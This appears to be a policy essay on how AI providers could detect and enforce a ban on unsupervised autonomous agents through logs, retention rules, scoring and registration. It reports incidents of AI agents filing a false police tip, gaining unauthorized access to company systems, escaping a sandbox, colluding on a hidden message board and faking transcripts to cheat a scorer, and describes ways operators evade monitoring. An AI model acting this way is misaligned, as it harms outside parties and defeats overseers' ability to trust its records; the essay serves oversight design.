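Providers already generate most of this metadata because they need it to bill customers and secure accounts. Ansari checked the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four count tokens for every request. Anthropic, for example, returns separate counts for input, output, reasoning, and text written to or read from a cache. Ansari expects that providers could soon comply with a rule requiring such counts.

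The cache count can help connect requests without anyone reading them. A cache stores the processed form of text that a customer sends repeatedly, so the provider does not have to process it again. A high count means that successive requests begin with the same text, as an agent's requests do when its loop repeats the same instructions. Chatbots also have fixed instructions, so a high count alone is weak evidence that a customer is running an agent.

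Providers also trace each request to an account, though Ansari distinguishes this from full know-your-customer checks. Google always logs administrative changes, but customers must separately enable the audit logs that record access to data. Google can also record complete requests and responses for other companies' models that it hosts. It writes those records to a database table that the customer owns, which makes them much more convenient for a customer checking its own software than for an investigator checking the customer.

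Anthropic and Google also sign some of their models' output. A signature is a code that the provider computes from the text with a secret key, and any later change to the text makes the code invalid. When the customer's software sends the text back in the next request, the provider can confirm that its model wrote it. Anthropic signs the model's reasoning. Google also signs tool calls, and follow-up requests to its Gemini 3 Pro model fail if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks the structure of tool calls without signing them, and Amazon logs activity without signing individual calls.

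These signatures protect the provider against a customer who rewrites an agent's history. Outside investigators cannot check them independently, and Ansari notes that no provider has deployed a version they can check. The signatures also cover only the model's requests, so a signature stays valid even if the model outputs an order for 40 coins and the firm's software buys 400.

### How long the records last

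Records made for billing and security are useful to an enforcer only while they exist. Providers delete the content of most requests within weeks.

| Arrangement | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or other people |
| OpenAI, modified abuse monitoring | No content in monitoring logs | Images and files in rare cases; some features still store data |
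| OpenAI, zero data retention | No content in monitoring logs, and less stored elsewhere | Possible child sexual abuse images; features that do not support the arrangement |
| Google, standard abuse monitoring | 90 days | The shorter tier below |
| Google, advanced-safety tier | 60 days | Covers designated models, including some of Anthropic's, in dual-use contexts |
| Anthropic's API, under its mid-2025 policy | Up to 30 days | Up to two years for content flagged as breaking its rules, and seven for the classifier scores |

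Ansari is the source for Google's periods, which come from the May documentation. Anthropic's are older and may have changed.

OpenAI's exceptions have an odd consequence for a ban on autonomy, because a customer who builds more of the agent can leave less evidence with the provider. If the traders run their agent through OpenAI's hosted agents service, they cannot get zero data retention, and OpenAI stores the agent's working data until someone deletes it. If they write their own loop and send ordinary requests, they can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps almost none of the content. OpenAI has to approve each application and might well refuse a four-person crypto firm, although it has been widening access to the arrangement.

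A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data in Canada, Japan or Britain must have either modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention. A company may choose one of these regions for ordinary legal reasons and, as a side effect, keep the text of its requests out of the monitoring logs.

OpenAI can withdraw a customer's exemption for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It can then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. But it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would give an unlawful operator time to stop, change methods or leave. A law against autonomous AI would probably have to let providers delay that notice.

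### The European duties

The EU's AI Act requires some logs to be kept longer, but its logging duties apply to high-risk AI systems, mainly those for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. The company that puts a system on the market and any organization that uses it in its work must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The company must also give authorities access to its logs on a reasoned request.

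The Act calls the first of these companies the "provider", which can be confusing. When a hiring product is built on another company's model, the Act's provider is the company that makes the hiring product. The inference provider that runs the model has no such duty just because it answers the requests. The Act has separate obligations for developers of general-purpose models, but they do not include keeping customers' requests.

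The duties for listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts, the date is now August 2, 2028. Trading on one's own account is not a listed use, so the four traders would not have to log anything even after the duties begin. The rules would cover an agent that screens job applicants for weeks at a time, whether or not anyone supervised it.

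### The false police tip

How long a provider needs to keep request logs depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and performed them. The instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting "anything destructive", but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. On a page about a killing, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The police department's system flagged the message as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators.

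Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on September 28. If the logs had been kept for only 30 days, the record would have been deleted on August 17, 42 days before Anthropic found it. A 60-day limit would have deleted it 12 days before, while a 90-day limit would have kept it for another 18 days. These were test logs, not customer logs. Anthropic disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

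Nobody had complained, so the discovery depended on someone going back through old records. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic had been reviewing test transcripts since July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving lower-risk ones until last. That order is sensible, but it delays the discovery of any problems in the lower-risk tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the company took nine more days to tell the police, who called the overall delay "unacceptable".

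Even a six-month retention period would have been too short for another of Anthropic's cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing records for outside investigators, the company noticed that its search had missed a batch of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, from January. At least 182 days, the time from January 31 to August 1, passed before Anthropic found it.

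Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It could correct the first search only because it still had the records. Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and a customer's agent might attract complaints much sooner. But they show the risk of basing the retention period on how long a provider expects its first search to take.

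### What investigators reconstructed from OpenAI's records

A company can also hold logs for days before it understands what they show. Fortune (2026) reported that the main part of the attack on Hugging Face began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

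OpenAI then let outside investigators examine its records. Two staff members from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and a contractor spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the unauthorized message board the agents had used to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

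The investigators reconstructed much of what happened by matching messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat the program that would score them. On July 10 one posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found on the internet. The next morning the same agent found a way to extract data by uploading a malicious dataset, and that afternoon another ran its own commands on the company's servers. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. The investigators could establish this only because the records included the agents' reasoning, since metadata would have shown only the burst of activity.

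The records also had serious gaps. They included approximate start and end times for each agent, but not the time of each action. OpenAI considered it impractical to recover those times, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts lacked some activity, partly because the agents' software environments had been reset. The investigators believed they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. They never learned why so many agents stopped at once early on July 12.

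The agents faked some of their transcripts because they expected the scoring program to read them. They had broken out of their restricted environment and replaced part of the system that carried out tool calls. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such faking in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests, but it could have missed subtler ones.

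OpenAI supplied the fuller set of transcripts for the investigators' last visit, on August 15 and 16. Under a strict 30-day limit, OpenAI would by then have deleted all transcripts from before July 16, including those of the entire attack. A company that knows it has a serious incident should suspend deletion, and OpenAI had copied the message board on July 20. But an enforcer can order a company to preserve records only after learning of the incident.

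An inference provider would usually have less information than METR did, because OpenAI ran these agents in its own test environment and could record what they did there.

### The cost of storage

Keeping everything for longer takes a lot of space. As an illustration, suppose a large provider answers a billion requests a day. If each takes 400 kilobytes to store in full, 180 days of logs come to:

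1,000,000,000 × 400 kilobytes × 180 = 72 petabytes

If the provider keeps only 200 bytes of metadata per request, the same period comes to:

1,000,000,000 × 200 bytes × 180 = 36 terabytes

The full log is 2,000 times larger. Four hundred kilobytes is roughly 100,000 tokens of text, about what a coding agent might send in one request late in a long job. The trading agent's requests are only 3,000 tokens, or 12 kilobytes, each. If every request were that size, the full log would shrink to about 2.2 petabytes.

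Storage is cheap compared with running the models. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the full 72-petabyte log would cost $1.44 million a month to store, and the metadata alone would cost $720. A billion requests of 100,000 tokens each would bring in $200 million a day at the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier. Even if discounts cut that revenue by 90 percent, storing the full log would cost about a quarter of 1 percent of it. Backups, security and making the log searchable would add to the cost, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

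The provider could also store repeated text only once. An agent's software commonly resends the whole history of a job with each request. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-step job sends 5.05 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Storing each passage once would make that job's log about 50 times smaller.

Content can reveal a lot about customers and the people they write about, which is a much stronger argument against keeping it for long than the price of disks. Metadata is less revealing, and a year of it would take only 73 terabytes in this example. A sensible rule would be to keep metadata for at least a year for every account, and to keep content for longer than a few weeks only where the metadata or a complaint gives a reason.

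### How logging fails

A log can have gaps because nobody recorded the relevant event. Request logs record what a model requested, whereas network logs record which outside computers a machine contacted. After Anthropic disclosed its test incidents, a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar asked the company whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The letter repeated an August question that Anthropic had not answered. The customer or a compute provider would usually hold the network logs for a customer's agent, so an investigator might need records from several companies to follow one action.

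Someone may also alter records afterward. By July 19 OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to the system that held their message board, and OpenAI made its copy of the board a day later. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the board significantly but could not rule it out. Providers should therefore store logs on a system that neither the agents nor the customer can reach.

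They can also make alterations detectable. The usual method is to compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of each record together with the fingerprint of the record before it. If *r* is a record, *h* its fingerprint and *H* the function that computes it, then:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Changing record 500 changes its fingerprint, and therefore the fingerprint of every later record. If the provider sends the latest fingerprint to a regulator each night, even its own staff cannot rewrite earlier records unnoticed. The method does not detect records that were false from the start, such as a faked tool result.

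A more ordinary problem is that API requests often don't show which ones belong to the same agent. This may be the worst problem for a ban with a time limit. Suppose the traders' software shuts down every 12 hours, saves a summary of its positions, and restarts with a new API key and a fresh history. A log organized by account would show one agent trading all week, but a log organized by key would show a series of 12-hour runs, each well within the 24-hour limit.

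The law could require customers to attach a fixed deployment number to every request from the same agent, much as OpenAI's Daybreak customers select a setting for an approved project. This would make honest customers easy to follow, but a dishonest customer could change the number each time the agent restarts, so the provider would still have to compare timing, tools and repeated text across the account. That would be much harder if the customer also spread requests across several accounts.

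Finally, some customers have zero data retention, but the provider still needs to know whom to bill and for how many tokens. A law could let hospitals and law firms keep that protection while requiring the provider to store the account, times, token counts and tool names for every customer. In the traders' case, those records would show that something had used an order-placing tool every five minutes for a week, but not whether the money was real.

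## Telling prohibited autonomy from ordinary use

To find prohibited agents in its request logs, a provider has to turn the ban's three conditions into observable signs. Timing and tool names give some evidence about the first two, but logs contain little evidence about supervision. Lawful agents far outnumber prohibited ones and leave most of the same traces.

### Signs of autonomy in a log

| Sign | What the provider measures | The traders' agent | Lawful uses that look the same |
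|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous requests | The longest stretch without a gap of, say, 30 minutes | Unbroken all week | Customer service, system monitoring, overnight batch jobs |
| Many tool calls per human message | Actions the model requests between two messages from a person | Hundreds a day, with no human message | Coding agents on a long task |
| Growing context | Whether each request is longer than the one before | Absent: about 3,000 tokens every time | Coding and research agents |
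| Parallel sessions | Separate lines of work at the same moment | Absent: one at a time | Developers who run several agents |
| Self-issued instructions | Instructions that match the model's earlier output | Weak: the software repeats fixed instructions | Teams of agents that assign one another work |

Continuous requests are the most direct evidence that nobody is giving input, because people sleep. If an account goes a whole week without a 30-minute gap between requests, either a program is sending them or several people are working in shifts. An online shop's support system lawfully runs this way, but it raises a legal question about what counts as human input. Shoppers start nearly every exchange, but they have no authority over the agent. If their questions count as human input, the agent will never reach the 24-hour limit, even if no employee has checked it for a month.

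A high number of tool calls per human message suggests that someone has delegated a long task, which is now ordinary. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) describes 32 test scenarios based on everyday AI use, which take an average of 90 tool calls, a million tokens and hours of running time. The provider may also struggle to count human messages, because a customer's software can put text from a program in the same field as text from a person. The provider then has to guess which is which from typing errors, irregular timing and changes of subject.

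A coding agent usually resends its history with each request, so a provider can recognize one long job by its growing context, the text that the model receives. The traders' software starts over every five minutes, so a provider looking for growing context would miss it.

Parallel sessions have also become common. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10 percent of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

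AI agents also instruct one another in ordinary use, so such instructions do not necessarily show that a system is acting without human direction. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) describes a software team whose agents do this routinely. In one week of November, 57 percent of the team's spending on Claude went on work that began with a message from another agent, and about 20 percent went on work started by people. The typical agent-started turn included about 500,000 tokens of context.

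The traders' agent clearly shows only two of the five signs. If a provider gave all five equal weight, it would treat busy software developers as more suspicious than the traders. To enforce this ban, the provider should rely mainly on continuous running and on calls to tools that can move money, send messages or change other people's systems.

### From requests to a score

The provider would begin by grouping requests into sessions, ideally with one agent's work in each. For the traders' account, the provider can link the four requests in a round because each answer appears in the next request. It can link the rounds because they all start with the same instructions, and the holdings at the end of one round reappear at the start of the next.

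If the rule for grouping requests is too strict, a restart makes one long-running agent look like several short ones. If it is too loose, forty support workers who use the same template on different shifts look like one agent running around the clock. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company had no reliable way to group independent API requests into sessions.

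The provider then computes features, which are numbers that summarize each session. A week of the traders' agent would give:

- longest unbroken stretch: 168 hours
- gap between rounds: 5 minutes, with almost no variation
- share of requests sent on Sunday: 14.3 percent, or one-seventh
- orders placed: up to 2,016
- messages that look human: none

To turn the features into a score, the provider can start with the odds that any agent is prohibited and multiply them by the strength of each piece of evidence:

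odds after = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × …

Each *L* is how many times more common a feature is among prohibited agents than among lawful ones. Suppose there are 2,000 lawful agents for every prohibited one, week-long running is 20 times more common among prohibited agents, and order-placing tools are 10 times more common. If an account has both features, the odds that its agent is prohibited rise 200-fold, from 1 to 2,000 to 1 to 10, so the account is still probably innocent.

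This multiplication works only if the features are independent. An agent that runs all week will also go a long time without a human message and send many requests on Sunday. If the provider counts these as three separate pieces of evidence, it will be far too confident.

Anthropic already scores accounts that it has banned for cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe a score from 0 to 100 that adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. They chose addition so that an account would still score highly if one of the three was missing or unclear. Addition makes sense for finding dangerous people, but it suits the autonomy ban less well because all three of the ban's conditions must hold. A coding agent with long runs and powerful tools could score highly even though an engineer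 is watching it closely. A better rule would require evidence that the system runs for a long time and has the power to act, and then have a reviewer judge whether it is supervised.

Reviewers, who might be staff or another AI model, next read the content of some high-scoring accounts where the provider has kept it. They should also read some low-scoring accounts to look for violations the score misses. But random sampling is a poor way to measure rare violations. If reviewers read 1,000 random accounts and find no violations, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. On a platform with 10 million accounts, there could still be up to about 30,000 prohibited agents. The provider would learn more by running its own unsupervised agents on disguised accounts and counting how many the search finds.

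Finally, the provider would have to revise its features and cutoffs often. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, showing that agents' token use there had grown about fourteenfold since February 2026. A cutoff that picked out unusual accounts in February might flag thousands of ordinary ones by the end of the year.

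### What providers have measured

Anthropic's February 2026 study shows how much a provider can learn about autonomy from its own records. The company analyzed sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API.

Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company could follow each session from start to finish. It measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat.

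Forty-five minutes is about a thirtieth of the 24-hour limit, so on these figures almost no one using Claude Code interactively would have come near it. But the figures are nearly a year old, and agents have changed a lot since. The research company Forrester says agents can now work independently for days or even months (Mawson, 2026, *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*). The length of a turn is also the wrong measure for the traders' agent, which runs all week in turns of a few seconds each.

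Claude Code users can approve each action or let Claude proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. If that is right, a provider that treated missing approvals as missing supervision would flag many of its most experienced users.

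For the API sample, Anthropic had Claude read each tool call with its surrounding text, rate its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and judge whether a person was involved. Claude found an apparent human role in 73 percent of tool calls, some kind of safeguard in 80 percent, and an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer, in 0.8 percent.

That leaves about 270,000 tool calls in the sample with no apparent human role, so the absence of a human is much too common to be suspicious on its own. The true number is probably higher, because Anthropic's staff checked Claude's judgments and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement that wasn't there. But staff could check only what appeared in the requests, and the company warns that a customer may have people reviewing an agent's work where the provider can't see.

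One group of tool calls, in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit, closely resembled the four traders' business. It averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real. Automated checks that a computer system was working properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. A provider that ranked accounts by autonomy alone would therefore investigate accounts running these checks before it investigated the traders.

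The API study has serious limits as a model for enforcement. Because Anthropic looked at tool calls one at a time, it could not tell how long any agent had been running, which is the ban's first condition. Agents that make many calls were overrepresented in the sample. Anthropic also left out any group with too few customers to protect their privacy. This is a good rule for research, but it could hide the rare conduct an enforcer wants to find.

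A provider would have far fewer tool calls to examine if it started with consequential actions and then looked for missing supervision, rather than starting with autonomy. The 0.8 percent figure corresponds to about 8,000 tool calls in the sample, compared with 270,000 that had no apparent human role. The provider would still depend on Claude to recognize which actions were consequential.

*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) offers a different kind of evidence, drawn from the spending records of businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card provider. Sunday's share of their weekly token use fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

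A reader objected in the article's comments that the pattern may only show when work arrives. An unsupervised support agent will still be busiest on weekdays if customers write then. The objection is sound, so weekly totals can't show how much AI use is autonomous, but they do help a provider judge a single account. The traders' Sunday share of 14.3 percent is more than twice the business average, although any lawful program that trades cryptocurrency or monitors a website would have the same share.

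### How providers found automated attacks

Providers' threat reports cover only the operations that providers caught, so they cannot establish a detection rate. They do give some idea of what exposed the operators and how long detection took.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). At its peak it made thousands of requests, several per second, too fast for a person to have approved each one. It also took in much more data than it produced as text, which suggested that it was analyzing stolen information instead of explaining things to a reader.

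The attackers had told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then needed ten days to map the campaign's full extent, banning accounts as it found them, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company gives no start date, so the total delay is unknown.

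The 24-hour ban might not have covered this campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data before a person approved what to take. If the operators kept to that pattern, they gave human input well within the limit while the AI did nearly all the work. A shorter limit would cover their campaign, but it would also cover many more coding agents.

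Some later operations involved people less. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that ran thirteen agents on a schedule to collect material from websites, with no human in the loop. The group's research into software vulnerabilities continued while its members were away. An ordinary media-monitoring company could run its agents on much the same schedule.

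Some of the slower cases involved stolen accounts. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, used one victim's API key for roughly three weeks. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and rotated them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. A provider looking for unusual accounts might miss this, because each account belongs to a real customer and also carries legitimate traffic. It would have a better chance of catching the misuse if it compared each account with its own past behavior.

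Providers sometimes got their first clue from outside the company. Anthropic identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigators at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with public reports on known hacking groups. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) notes that the email address behind at least one account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. In that case the registration details helped more than any measure of autonomy would have.

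A reviewer may learn little from a sample of conversations. In one network of fake dating apps, Anthropic found that more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in that time. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service. No single conversation revealed that the apps were charging people who believed they were talking to humans, so a reviewer could see the deception only by looking at the whole operation.

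OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another scam network that combined people typing prompts into ChatGPT with an automated chatbot. If the provider used a single 24-hour clock for the whole account, each typed prompt would reset it, even if nobody had looked at the chatbot for days.

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four-fifths had misused Claude Code, a tool many ordinary developers also use. The most dangerous attackers often didn't stand out by the type or number of techniques they used. The state-sponsored group from September 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software to chain the steps together. As of June 2026, Anthropic was still developing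 ways to detect that kind of multistep autonomy.

These cases probably make detection look easier than it would be under a ban. The attackers broke into computers, stole keys or deceived people, which gave providers and outsiders something to notice besides autonomy. The four traders do none of this. They pay their bills, their agent's requests look harmless, and nobody outside the firm has a reason to complain until the agent does something badly wrong.

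### Whether heavy use stands out

A provider could avoid much of this analysis if autonomous agents used far more computing power than other customers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that monitoring computing use would work even for serious misuse. They argue that watching for abnormal amounts of inference could help a cloud company detect dangerous tasks that benefit from a lot of it, such as searching code for vulnerabilities. But they are uncertain whether such tasks need enough inference to stand out, or will continue to.

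Current use supports their doubts. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers have been spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At the $7 a day per agent assumed earlier, $23,000 would pay for nearly 3,300 trading agents. On OpenRouter, agents use nearly five times as many tokens as people do, and more than 85 percent of the agents' tokens come from cached prompts, which are mostly repeated text.

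A single instruction can also use billions of tokens. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by the developer account rulestack, describes one prompt that kept a coding agent and its helpers running for 23 hours. The traders' agent would need almost three years to use that many tokens. Yet the coding job stayed within the 24-hour limit, while the trading agent would break it every week using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

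Goemans and colleagues are right about the problem with volume, which is worse for a ban on autonomy than for the misuse they had in mind. A vulnerability search benefits from more inference, but an unsupervised agent may need very little, since the lack of supervision is what makes it unlawful.

Volume can still help when combined with other evidence, as they propose. A sudden increase in use might justify inspecting selected logs if a classifier had also found signs of dangerous content, unless the activity fitted the known purposes of a verified customer. The equivalent for the autonomy ban would be a change in an account's usual pattern of activity. If the traders' account had been inactive every night for six months and then began placing orders at 3 a.m., the change would be informative even though the extra tokens cost only a few dollars.

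### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate search can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. The following figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many prohibited agents there would be.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts. A thousand run prohibited agents, 2 million run lawful agents, and the remaining 7,999,000 run no agents at all. The search flags 90 percent of prohibited agents, 1 percent of lawful agents and 0.01 percent of the other accounts:

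prohibited agents: 1,000 × 90% = 900 true flags

lawful agents: 2,000,000 × 1% = 20,000 false flags

other accounts: 7,999,000 × 0.01% ≈ 800 false flags

share of flags that are right: 900 ÷ (900 + 20,000 + 800) ≈ 4%

Only about one in 24 flagged accounts would be running a prohibited agent. The search would still be useful, because the rate among all accounts is 1 in 10,000, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to close someone's account.

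The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. With 10,000 prohibited agents instead of 1,000, about 30 percent of flags would be correct. With 5 million lawful agents instead of 2 million, fewer than 2 percent would be correct. The second change is more likely for a provider that mostly serves businesses. In 2025 Anthropic found automation patterns in 77 percent of business use of its API, although automating a task is not the same as leaving an agent to run alone.

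The provider could try to improve the search in several ways:

| Change | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 20,800 | 4% |
| Detect every prohibited agent | 1,000 | 20,800 | 5% |
| Never flag an account without an agent | 900 | 20,000 | 4% |
| Flag 0.1% of lawful agents instead of 1% | 900 | 2,800 | 24% |
| Have 90% of lawful agents register, and search only the rest | 900 | 2,800 | 24% |
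| Combine registration with the 0.1% rate | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

Finding the last hundred prohibited agents barely changes the share of flags that are correct, because almost all false flags come from lawful agents. Cutting the false-alarm rate for lawful agents to a tenth, or removing nine-tenths of those agents from the search, greatly raises that share. Either change reduces the number of false flags from 20,800 to 2,800.

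Registration is more practical than detecting unsupervised agents from usage logs. To reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the provider would have to distinguish supervised agents from unsupervised ones much more accurately than its logs allow. Under a registration rule, the operator would declare the agent's hours, its tools and the person responsible for it, and attach a deployment number to its requests. The provider would then search for long-running agents without a number.

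Registration would also make the remaining mistakes less unfair. Of the 2,800 false flags, 2,000 would fall on agents that complied with the autonomy ban but whose operators had failed to register them as required. So 2,900 of the 3,700 flagged accounts, or 78 percent, would have violated one rule or the other. But registration would impose a new duty on the operators of 2 million agents, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. A legislature could reduce that burden by requiring registration only for agents that can act on outside systems.

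The obvious weakness is that people can lie when they register. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 prohibited operators lied. The search would find 630 prohibited agents instead of 900, and the share of correct flags would fall from 24 to 18 percent. Spot checks would catch few of the 300. If the provider called 1 percent of both the 1.8 million lawful registrants and the false ones, it would make about 18,000 calls and reach, on average, three people who had lied.

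The provider would do better to focus its calls on registered agents that run all night and use tools with serious consequences. It could also compare each agent's activity with its declaration, which would expose the traders if they had described their agent as a research tool. But they could truthfully register it as a trading agent and name one of the four as its night supervisor. If that person went to bed with the phone switched off, the request log would look the same as if someone were watching.

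## Acting on a suspicious account

In the earlier example, only about one flag in 24 was correct, so a provider needs a response that an innocent customer can tolerate. Suppose the search flags two accounts, one belonging to the four traders and the other to a freight broker whose agent rebooks delayed trucks all night while a dispatcher watches the bookings on a separate screen. Both agents run continuously, use tools that spend money, and receive no messages from a person.

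### Reviewing the flag

*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing threats of violence. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff examine the flagged conversation, the messages around it and the user's behavior over time. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to a more detailed investigation.

Reviewers would find prohibited autonomy harder to identify than threats, which usually appear in the text, because supervision happens in the customer's office. The traders' instructions name a real exchange and a loss limit but don't mention anyone to alert. The broker instructs the agent to send unusual bookings to a dispatch desk, but reviewers can't see whether anyone is at the desk. If either customer has zero data retention, reviewers have only times, token counts and tool names.

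The earlier search produced 21,700 flags. If each takes half an hour to review at $60 an hour, one round costs:

21,700 × 0.5 × $60 = $651,000

A provider that searched every month would need nearly 70 full-time reviewers. If most lawful operators registered their agents, the flags would fall to 3,700, and about a dozen reviewers could handle them. Another AI model could do the first reading at lower cost, but it would lack the same information as the human reviewers because it would be working from the same log.

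### Asking the customer

The simplest way to check whether someone is supervising an agent is to telephone the person the customer registered as responsible. For example, a broker's dispatcher might answer at 3 a.m. and explain the last two bookings. The reviewer then asks the dispatcher to pause the agent for a minute and closes the flag once the requests stop. The pause tests whether the dispatcher can halt the agent, an ability that is hard to fake.

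The traders' night supervisor has switched the phone off, so the provider's call goes unanswered. One missed call proves little, since a dispatcher might be away from the desk. Two missed calls on different nights are better evidence about supervision than anything in the usage log.

Calling the customer also warns them. American banks may ask about an odd payment, but the law forbids them to reveal that they have reported it, because a money launderer who knew would move the money. A provider enforcing an autonomy ban can be more open, because if the traders respond by paying someone to watch the agent at night, the violation ends. An operator with worse intentions might copy the software and leave, so the provider should skip the call when the log shows signs of something like an attack on other people's computers.

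### Slowing or stopping the agent

| Measure | Effect on the traders | Effect on the broker, if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow requests to one round an hour | The agent trades on stale prices | Some trucks wait, and the dispatcher notices |
| Refuse requests that offer spending tools | The agent can describe the holdings but not trade | Staff rebook trucks by hand |
| Suspend the account | The agent stops with its holdings unsold | Night bookings stop, and so does any other work on the account |
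| Close the account | The same, permanently | The broker must rebuild its system on another company's model |

Stopping an agent abruptly can cause the kind of harm the ban is meant to prevent. If the price of the traders' coins falls 20 percent overnight, a suspended agent cannot sell at the 5 percent loss limit. The provider cannot sell for the traders, because the customer's own software places the orders. In most cases, the provider should give perhaps 12 hours' notice, then block the spending tools before restricting the rest of the account. It should suspend the agent immediately only when the agent appears to be harming outsiders.

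If an unplanned day without its agent costs a lawful business $2,000, suspending accounts on the flag alone would stop 20,000 lawful agents at a cost of $40 million, or about $44,000 for each of the 900 prohibited agents caught. If telephone calls first cleared 95 percent of the lawful agents, the cost would fall to $2 million, or about $2,200 for each prohibited agent. The $2,000 is a guess, but a call costs so little that calling before suspending would be worthwhile even if the true figure were much lower.

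Under typical terms of service, the broker would bear most of its own loss. A legislature that orders providers to suspend accounts should decide who pays for mistaken suspensions, since a provider that pays nothing has little reason to make the calls.

### Preserving the evidence

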